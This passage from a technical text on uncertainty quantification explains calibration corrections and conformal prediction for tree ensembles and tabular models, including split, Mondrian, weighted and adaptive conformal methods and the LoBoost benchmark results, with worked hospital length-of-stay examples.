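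All the corrections Wessel and Allen tried made the CRPS slightly worse. The uncorrected forecasts had little overall miscalibration to remove, so errors in the estimated maps could easily outweigh the gain. Data on the chosen outcomes were also scarce. They refitted the corrections every week on the previous 182 days, and prices were negative in only about 2% of hours from 2015 to 2020. At that rate, each fit would use fewer than 100 negative prices, many of them probably from the same few days.

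### Out-of-bag correction for forests

Correcting a random forest does not require setting data aside. Alakuş and colleagues describe a procedure by Roy and Larocque (2020) that searches for a working level, which is the nominal level to request to get the desired coverage. For each training case, the procedure builds an interval using only the trees trained without that case. It then adjusts the requested level until the share of these intervals that contain their outcomes is close enough to the target.

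For house prices in Ames, Iowa, Alakuş and colleagues wanted 95% intervals and accepted out-of-bag coverage between 94.5% and 95.5%. For three ways of building intervals from a forest, the procedure gave working levels of 86%, 88% and 90%, so the uncorrected intervals were too wide. On about 880 test houses, the corrected intervals contained 96% of the prices, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

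The simulations covered 28 settings, with 200 to 5,000 training cases. Nominal 95% intervals from quantile regression forests, which had no correction, contained 97.5% of outcomes on average. A closely related method that used a working level came close to 95%. The comparison shows the effect of the correction fairly well, but it shows less well which method is best, because several competitors would probably also have improved with a working level.

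Like a single variance factor, a working level applies to every case, so it can't repair differences between groups, and it corrects only one nominal level at a time. To correct the whole distribution, one could instead learn a PIT map from out-of-bag PIT values. With either approach, the final intervals may be slightly too wide, because out-of-bag predictions average fewer trees than predictions for new cases.

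### Calibration penalties during training

Another approach is to make calibration part of the training loss. Desobry, Zhalieva and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization*, point out that a proper scoring rule does not ensure calibration when the model cannot represent the true distribution. They add a penalty to the average score:

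$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N S(F_i,y_i)+\lambda R,\qquad R=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\big|p_j-\hat T(p_j)\big|^k .$$

Here $\hat T(p_j)$ is the share of PIT values up to level $p_j$, the power $k$ is at least 1, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on calibration. An ordinary count won't work for training by gradients, because moving a PIT value slightly usually leaves the count unchanged. They therefore replace each yes-or-no comparison by a smooth step,

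$$\hat T(p)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s\big(\tau(p-Z_i)\big),\qquad s(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},$$

where $Z_i$ is the PIT value of case $i$ and $\tau$ sets how steep the step is. On 18 datasets with several outcomes per case, such penalties improved the calibration of neural networks without making their predictions less accurate.

Most tests of these penalties have used neural networks, and even for those it is doubtful that penalties work better than correcting the distribution after training. In a thesis that includes a large comparison of neural networks, Dheur found that corrections after training consistently gave better calibration than penalties.

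Boosting needs a gradient for each case, and the penalty does have one. With $k=2$ and a normal distribution, let $z_i=(y_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ and let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density. Then

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial\log\sigma_i}=-z_i\,\varphi(z_i)\,\frac{2\tau}{MN}\sum_{j=1}^M\big(p_j-\hat T(p_j)\big)\,s'\big(\tau(p_j-Z_i)\big).$$

When the distributions are too narrow, $\hat T(0.9)$ is below 0.9. The gradient is then negative for a patient with a PIT value near 0.9, so a step against it widens the distribution. XGBoost and LightGBM also use a second derivative for each case, but the penalty depends on all the cases jointly, so its second derivatives don't split into one per case. One could use the Fisher information of the score instead, as NGBoost does.

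Overfitting is a more serious obstacle. In the earlier example of memorization, the 80-year-old's training PIT value is 0.53 after 500 rounds. If NGBoost memorizes most patients in this way, their training PIT values cluster around 0.5, as they would if the predictive distributions were too wide. The penalty would then narrow the distributions further, even though new patients need wider ones.

Boosting would therefore have to measure calibration on cases not used to fit the trees. *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024) suggests a way to do this. At each training step, its method fits a PIT map to a separate calibration set and trains the network on the log score of the remapped distribution. A boosting version could hold the map fixed within each round, so that the loss is again a sum over individual cases with ordinary gradients. It would still need a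 third set of cases to choose the number of rounds.

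## Conformal prediction with tree ensembles

Most of the corrections in the previous section bring coverage close to the nominal level but are not guaranteed to do so. Conformal prediction also uses held-out errors, but it guarantees marginal coverage of at least the nominal level, for any model and any sample size, if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable, as it is when they are all random draws from one population.

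### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, starts with trees fitted to the training data. For each of $n$ calibration cases, compute the absolute error $s_i=|y_i-\hat m(x_i)|$. Sort these errors and take the $k$-th smallest as the cut-off $\hat q$, with

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

Every new patient then gets the interval $\hat m(x)\pm\hat q$.

With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4.2 days, a patient with a predicted stay of 10 days gets an interval from 5.8 to 14.2 days.

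The proof depends only on the ranks of the errors. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new patient's error equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among itself and the 99 calibration errors. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is at most 90, which has probability 90/100. For general $n$ the probability is $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by less than $1/(n+1)$. Ties, which are common when stays are recorded in whole days, can only raise the coverage.

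If $k$ is larger than $n$, no calibration error is large enough and the interval has to be infinite. This happens with fewer than 9 calibration cases for a 90% interval and fewer than 99 for a 99% interval.

The argument does not depend on the trees, the shape of the noise or the accuracy of the predictions. But the calibration cases must not be used in any part of the fit, including choosing the number of boosting rounds.

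### Coverage after one calibration

The guaranteed 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new patients. A hospital calibrates once and then uses the same cut-off for months, so it cares about the coverage of that particular cut-off. For continuous errors, this coverage has a known distribution, Beta$(k,\,n+1-k)$, whatever the model:

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Range that contains the coverage for 90% of calibration sets |
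|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 77% to 98% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 85% to 94% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% |
| 9,999 | 0.3 points | 89.5% to 90.5% |

About 1,000 calibration cases are therefore enough for most purposes. With only 99, intervals based on the 90th smallest error have a true coverage of at least 90% for 54% of calibration sets. A cautious user can take the 94th smallest error instead, which widens the intervals but raises that share to 94%.

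The test set also adds noise to measured coverage. The smallest dataset in the comparison by Santos and colleagues leaves about 376 cases for calibration and 225 for testing, so coverage measured on a single split would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Their average coverage over 50 splits was 90.2%.

### Dividing errors by a predicted spread

A single cut-off gives every patient an interval of the same width. For the two halves of patients with standard deviations of 1 and 5 days, the cut-off would be 6.4 days if the predicted means are right. The intervals would then contain nearly every outcome in the first half and 80% in the second, which still averages to the guaranteed 90%.

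The usual improvement divides each error by a predicted spread $\hat\sigma(x)$ before sorting and uses the interval $\hat m(x)\pm\hat q\,\hat\sigma(x)$. If the predicted spreads are right, the cut-off is about 1.645, and the intervals extend 1.6 days either side of the prediction for the first half and 8.2 days for the second. Coverage is then 90% in both halves, and the average width falls from 12.8 to 9.9 days.

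The spread can be estimated by a second model trained to predict the size of the first model's errors. Those errors should be measured on cases that the first model was not trained on.

A model like NGBoost already predicts a spread, so the conformal correction resembles variance rescaling, except that the factor is chosen to give the right coverage at one level instead of the best score. The correction is also less sensitive to outliers. In the earlier example, one extreme error among 100 doubled the variance factor, but the conformal cut-off is the 91st smallest ratio, which a single outlier hardly moves.

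Santos and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to NGBoost on their 11 datasets. Before rescaling, coverage of the 90% intervals ranged from 83% to 95% across the datasets. Afterwards, it ranged from 89.9% to 90.3%. The interval score changed by about 3% at most, which is not very surprising because the score is flat around the best width. For a normally distributed outcome, intervals that contain 81% of outcomes instead of 90% raise the expected interval score by only 6%.

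Like variance rescaling, this single factor can't repair spreads that are too small for some patients and too large for others.

### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed a version for models that predict quantiles in 2019. Two quantile models state the ends of an interval, $\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x)$ and $\hat q_{\text{hi}}(x)$, and the error of a calibration case is

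$$s=\max\{\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x)-y,\ \ y-\hat q_{\text{hi}}(x)\}.$$

The error is positive if the outcome falls outside the interval and negative if it falls inside. If the stated interval is 4 to 12 days, a stay of 15 days has an error of 3 and a stay of 9 days has an error of −3. The corrected interval runs from $\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x)-\hat q$ to $\hat q_{\text{hi}}(x)+\hat q$, where the cut-off $\hat q$ is again the $k$-th smallest error. A cut-off of 1.5 widens the interval from 4 to 12 days to 2.5 to 13.5 days. If the original intervals were too wide, the cut-off can be negative, and a cut-off of −1 narrows the same interval to 5 to 11 days. A negative cut-off can also make a very short interval empty.

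The method keeps what the quantile models have learned about skewness and changing width, and it corrects for small leaves or too many rounds. However, it moves the ends of every interval by the same number of days. Suppose the quantiles for the two halves with standard deviations of 1 and 5 days are both a fifth too close to the mean, so coverage is 81% in each. The cut-off is then 0.64 days, which is large relative to the spread in the first half and small relative to that in the second, so coverage rises to 95% and 85%. Dividing the errors by the predicted spread would give 90% in both. Moving the ends by a constant works better when the missing width is about the same for everyone.

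The standard version also controls only the total miss rate. A hospital that plans around the upper end of the interval can compute separate cut-offs for the two ends, each set for a 5% miss rate. The total miss rate is then still at most 10%, and no more than 5% of stays should exceed the upper end.

### Separate cut-offs for groups

If men and women, or emergency and planned admissions, have errors of different sizes, one can run split conformal prediction separately in each group, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument applies within each group, so coverage is at least 90% in each. In the example with stated spreads of 0.8 and 1.25, the cut-offs become 2.06 for women and 1.32 for men, and both groups get 90% coverage.

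Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer calibration cases per group. Dividing 2,000 cases among 20 groups leaves about 100 in each, so coverage in a typical group misses the target by 3 percentage points. Very small groups also tend to overcover because $k$ is rounded up. For a group of 18, the threshold is the largest error, which gives an average coverage of 18/19, or 94.7%.

Boström and Johansson's version groups cases by how hard they are to predict, rather than by categories in the table. LoCART, by Cabezas and colleagues, fits a regression tree to the calibration errors and uses its leaves as groups. If the same errors also determine the cut-offs, the exact guarantee no longer applies, although coverage in the tests by Santos and colleagues stayed between 89.5% and 90.2%.

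### LoBoost: groups from the boosted trees

Santos and colleagues' method, LoBoost, gets its groups from the boosted model itself. Each patient's path through the ensemble is the sequence of leaves the patient reaches, one per tree. Two patients belong to the same group at depth $k$ if they share a leaf in each of the first $k$ trees.

In the four-patient ensemble from the first section, for example, the first tree separates patients over 75 from the rest, and the second splits at 60. Together, the trees divide patients into three groups: under 60, from 60 to 75, and over 75.

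The algorithm starts with all calibration cases in one group and splits it by the leaves of one tree after another. It stops splitting a group that has fewer than 50 calibration cases or fewer than 0.5% of them, whichever is larger. Many groups end up below this minimum, so the algorithm merges each of them into the most similar remaining group. Similarity depends on how many leaves the groups share, and a tree counts for more if its leaf values differ more. Each final group gets its own cut-off. A new patient whose path matches no group gets the cut-off computed from all calibration cases, which happened for at most 1.1% of test cases.

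The early trees matter most because boosting usually makes its largest corrections first. Patients who fall in the same leaves of the first $k$ trees receive identical corrections from those trees, so only later trees can make their predictions differ. Most final groups depended on one to three trees. When Santos and colleagues shuffled the order of the trees, the interval score became significantly worse on six of the 11 datasets.

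Because the calibration cases' features help to form the groups, the exact guarantee for fixed groups doesn't carry over directly. Instead there is a bound on how far coverage at a given $x$ can be from the nominal level. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

$$\Omega(x)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2M}}+\frac2M ,$$

where $M$ is the number of calibration cases in the group and $\Omega(x)$ measures how much the distribution of errors varies within it. For a typical group of 90 cases and $\delta=0.1$, the last two terms already add up to 15 percentage points. The bound explains the trade-off between small, uniform groups and large ones, but is too loose to certify anything.

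In the tests, all conformal methods used the same boosted trees and the same calibration cases. Compared with a single cut-off, LoBoost had a significantly better interval score on seven of the 11 datasets according to the results table, although Santos and colleagues count eight in their text. The two wine datasets were ties, and LoBoost was slightly worse on pupils' test scores and power plant output. The next table gives the interval score of four adaptive methods as a percentage of the score with a single cut-off, so lower is better:

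| Dataset | LoBoost | LoCART | Difficulty bins | Errors divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 99 | 97 | 101 | 86 |
| Red wine ratings | 100 | 99 | 102 | 100 |
| Pupils' test scores | 101 | 101 | 104 | 101 |
| White wine ratings | 100 | 99 | 95 | 100 |
| Power plant output | 100 | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Electrical grid | 99 | 96 | 97 | 89 |
| Bike rentals | 97 | 84 | 79 | 74 |
| Use of medical care | 77 | 73 | 73 | 70 |
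| Superconductors | 92 | 80 | 75 | 76 |
| Wave energy | 75 | 72 | 60 | 64 |
| GPU computing times | 93 | 62 | 65 | 55 |

On the medical data, LoBoost also raised worst-slab coverage from 0.657 to 0.826. Santos and colleagues searched for the worst slab and measured its coverage on the same test cases, so both numbers are too low, but the improvement is too large for the search to explain. LoBoost had higher worst-slab coverage than a single cut-off on all 11 datasets, though often by only a percentage point or less.

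Adapting the interval width clearly helps on the larger datasets, but LoBoost is not the best way to do it, since at least one competitor had a better average score on every dataset. In a separate comparison in the appendix, LoBoost scores better on some datasets than it does in the main comparison. Its score for bike rentals, for example, is 161 instead of 184, which would put it level with LoCART. It is therefore uncertain how far LoBoost trails its competitors.

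LoBoost's main advantage is speed. On the superconductor data, it took half a second after the trees were fitted. LoCART also took less than a second, while dividing by a predicted spread took 80 seconds. But tuning and fitting the trees took about four hours, so most users would hardly notice the difference.

LoBoost fails when a feature affects the noise but not the mean. Santos and colleagues simulated an outcome whose mean depends only on $X_1$ and whose noise depends only on $X_2$, with a standard deviation that rises from 0.2 to 1.4. Because boosting reduces squared error, the trees gained little from splitting on $X_2$, which accounted for 0.66% of their total improvement. LoBoost's groups therefore mixed low-noise and high-noise cases. Its intervals contained too many outcomes at low values of $X_2$ and too few at high ones, and it was only slightly better than a single cut-off. LoCART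 and the predicted spread, which both learn from the errors, followed the noise closely. Quantile regression forests have the same weakness as LoBoost, which is a good reason to prefer methods that model the errors directly.

### Conformal predictive systems

Conformal prediction can also return a whole distribution. This version uses the signed errors $y_i-\hat m(x_i)$ instead of absolute errors and adds each of them to the new patient's prediction. If nine calibration patients had errors of −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 days and the new patient's predicted stay is 8 days, the nine values are 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 17. A new outcome is equally likely to fall in any of the ten gaps between and beyond these values, so the 10% quantile is 4 days, the median 8 days and the 90% quantile 17 days. The distribution gives a 10% probability to stays over 17 days but does not specify how long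 they might be.

The same rank argument shows that the PIT values are exactly uniform if each outcome's PIT value is drawn uniformly at random from the range of probability that its gap covers. This guarantees probabilistic calibration in finite samples. The PIT map in the previous section, built from nine held-out values, is a system of this kind that uses PIT values instead of errors.

If the errors are used as they are, every patient gets a distribution of the same shape and width. Dividing each error by its predicted spread and multiplying by the new patient's predicted spread lets the width vary between patients. Collecting errors separately for different groups lets the shape vary between groups as well.

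Landsgesell and colleagues included such systems in their benchmark. They built them with the Python package crepes from the predictions of XGBoost, CatBoost and the foundation model TabICLv2. Here are the mean CRPS ranks, with some of the models that predict distributions directly for comparison:

| Model | Mean CRPS rank |
|---|---|
| TabICLv2, its own distribution | 14.1 |
| TabICLv2, conformal | 32.0 |
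| XGBoost with several values per leaf | 39.0 |
| NGBoost, normal | 39.8 |
| CatBoost, conformal | 40.9 |
| XGBoostLSS, normal | 42.1 |
| XGBoost, conformal | 42.9 |
| CatBoost, conformal with groups | 43.7 |
| XGBoost, conformal with groups | 45.6 |

Conformal XGBoost performs about as well as the parametric boosting models and slightly worse than NGBoost, which is a decent result for a method that needs only point predictions and no distribution family. Splitting the errors into separate groups made the results worse, probably because at most 2,400 training cases leave few errors for each group.

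For TabICLv2, the conformal version was much worse than the original. The wrapper takes the centre of each predicted distribution and surrounds it with errors from other cases, which discards most of the network's information about the distribution's shape. Landsgesell and colleagues add that coverage did not necessarily move closer to the nominal level either, when they measured the gap in each test fold before averaging. With at most 600 cases per fold, sampling noise alone has a standard deviation of at least 1.2 percentage points, so there was little detectable coverage error left to remove.

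### Out-of-bag errors in place of a calibration set

In a random forest, the $k$-th smallest out-of-bag error can serve as the cut-off, so a forest trained on 1,000 patients has 1,000 errors for calibration.

The rank argument fails here because it requires one fixed function to produce all the errors. The forest uses all of its trees to predict a new patient's outcome, but only about 37% of them, a different subset each time, to predict each training patient's outcome. Each training patient's outcome has also influenced the predictions for the others, while the new patient's outcome has influenced none. The first difference usually makes the intervals slightly too wide. The effect of the second follows no general rule, and a contrived algorithm could make coverage arbitrarily bad.

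The jackknife+-after-bootstrap (Kim, Xu and Barber, 2020) restores part of the guarantee. For each training patient $i$, it predicts the new patient's outcome using only the trees that left $i$ out, then subtracts and adds $i$'s out-of-bag error to get a lower and an upper value. A nominal 90% interval runs from about the 10% quantile of the lower values to the 90% quantile of the upper ones. Under a minor technical condition on the number of trees, coverage is at least $1-2\alpha$, so this interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. In practice, its coverage is usually close to 90%.

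Simulations suggest that the lost guarantee matters little for ordinary forests. Alakuş and colleagues compared 11 methods at a nominal level of 95%, including split conformal prediction and constant-width intervals from out-of-bag errors. Only one of the 308 average coverages was below 94%, and it belonged to neither of these two methods. The team's own method gave the shortest intervals, and the out-of-bag intervals were among the next shortest. Split conformal intervals were longer, presumably because their forest had fewer training cases.

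### Foundation models and BART after correction

Zhao and colleagues applied nine conformal corrections to BART and to the seven tabular foundation models that predict distributions. Four compute a single cut-off for all cases from absolute errors, scaled errors, quantile errors or PIT values. The other five adapt to the features, for example by giving more weight to calibration cases similar to the new one.

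BART gained the most from conformalised quantile regression, which brought the coverage of its overly wide 90% intervals close to the nominal level and made them considerably narrower. The correction changed little for the foundation models, except that it widened the intervals of TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-2.5. BART's intervals were still wider than those of all seven foundation models.

The corrections did not reliably help the worst-covered groups. BART's worst-slab coverage dropped once its intervals had the right average width. More surprisingly, none of the five adaptive corrections consistently improved worst-slab coverage, though some did for particular models and nominal levels.

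This may be because the datasets had at most 10,000 cases, so each region of the feature space contained few calibration cases. Worst-slab coverage is also a noisy measure, which may have hidden a modest improvement. The scarcity of nearby cases also caused some adaptive methods to return infinite intervals, especially at high nominal levels. Split conformal prediction does the same with fewer than nine cases, for the same reason.

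Zhao and colleagues did not correct XGBoost's 199 quantiles, which were by far the worst calibrated in their tests. Conformalised quantile regression would have fixed the marginal coverage of XGBoost's intervals. But it would have done so by moving both ends of every interval outwards by the same amount, which does not re-centre misplaced intervals, so the corrected intervals would have been very wide.

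### Objections to conformal intervals

The most common complaint is that the guarantee concerns only an average over patients. More data does not remove this limitation. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the coverage of split conformal intervals at features $x$ approaches

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|Y-\tilde m(x)|\le q\mid X=x\big)$$

as the data grow, where $\tilde m$ is the function that the model converges to and $q$ is the limit of the cut-off. Nothing makes this equal to 90% at any particular $x$, even if the predicted means are perfect.

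Without further assumptions, no method, conformal or otherwise, can guarantee coverage at every feature value. But one can define the errors so that their distribution depends as little as possible on the features. If the predicted spread or quantiles are nearly right, coverage at each feature value will be nearly right too. If they are not, the guarantee still holds for average coverage. One can also set separate cut-offs for groups that matter for a decision.

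Conformal prediction should give a poor model wide intervals, though some critics also count this against it. On the bike rental data, Santos and colleagues got intervals with an average width of 117 rentals from tuned boosted trees with a single cut-off, and 196 from rescaled NGBoost. Both had 90% coverage, but NGBoost's typical error was 83 rentals, compared with 39 for the tuned trees. Narrower intervals require a better model. The danger is that people take correct coverage as evidence of a good model, although a model that predicted the same number for every case would also have correct coverage.

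Calibration also uses up data. Setting aside 1,000 cases out of 100,000 makes little difference, but setting aside 100 out of 500 weakens the trees and typically leaves coverage 3 percentage points off the nominal level. One remedy is cross-validation, which lets every case supply a held-out error. A version called CV+ guarantees 80% coverage for nominal 90% intervals, the same as the bootstrap method for forests.

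Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, doesn't split the data and keeps the full 90% coverage guarantee. For each candidate outcome, it adds the new patient to the training data with that outcome, refits the model, and keeps the candidate if the patient's error is not among the largest. Alakuş and colleagues note that it gives shorter intervals than the split version, but 90 possible lengths of stay would require 90 refits per patient.

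Many people calibrate on a split and then refit the trees on all the data while keeping the cut-off. The proof does not cover this procedure. If the extra data improve the trees, the intervals will usually be a little too wide.

### Changing conditions

The most serious objection is that the cases may not be exchangeable. If the standard deviation of the noise rises by 30% after calibration, for example because a hospital starts to admit more complicated cases, normal intervals that used to contain 90% of outcomes will contain 79%. A test set from a later period can reveal this drop, which no amount of old calibration data would.

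Weighted conformal prediction handles one kind of change, in which the mix of patients shifts but patients with given features have the same distribution of outcomes as before. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced it in 2019. Each calibration error gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{density of } x \text{ among new cases}}{\text{density of } x \text{ among calibration cases}},$$

and the cut-off is a weighted quantile of the errors. The new case gets its weight too, placed at infinity, which plays the role of the $+1$ in the ordinary formula.

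Suppose 80% of new patients belong to the half with a standard deviation of 5 days, up from 50%. Intervals based on the old cut-off of 6.4 days would contain 84% of the new patients' outcomes. Weighting calibration cases by 1.6 in the noisy half and 0.4 in the other raises the cut-off to 7.7 days, which restores 90% coverage. Unequal weights make the cut-off noisier, so 1,000 weighted calibration cases give about the same precision as 735 equally weighted ones.

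The guarantee is exact only if the weights are. In practice they have to be estimated, usually with a classifier trained to distinguish new cases from old ones. Boosted trees can do this, but their probabilities need to be well calibrated. If some new patients are unlike anyone in the calibration set, no weights can correct for the difference. Weighting also doesn't help when treatment changes and similar patients start to go home earlier.

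Online versions make no assumption about what changes. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the user keeps adjusting the requested miss rate $\alpha_t$ as outcomes come in:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed its outcome and 0 otherwise. With a 90% target and $\gamma=0.01$, each miss lowers the requested miss rate by 0.9 points, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.1 points. Nine hits therefore offset one miss, and the long-run share of misses has to settle at 10%.

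For any sequence of outcomes, the share of misses over $T$ cases differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. With $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000. A larger $\gamma$ tightens the bound and makes the intervals adapt faster, but it also makes their widths fluctuate more.

The guarantee is again only an average, now over the whole sequence. The intervals can be too narrow for weeks after a sudden change and too wide later, and a badly wrong model can satisfy the bound by alternating between infinite intervals and uselessly short ones. The method also needs prompt feedback. A price forecaster sees the outcome within the hour, but a hospital doesn't learn that a patient will stay 40 days until most of those days have passed.
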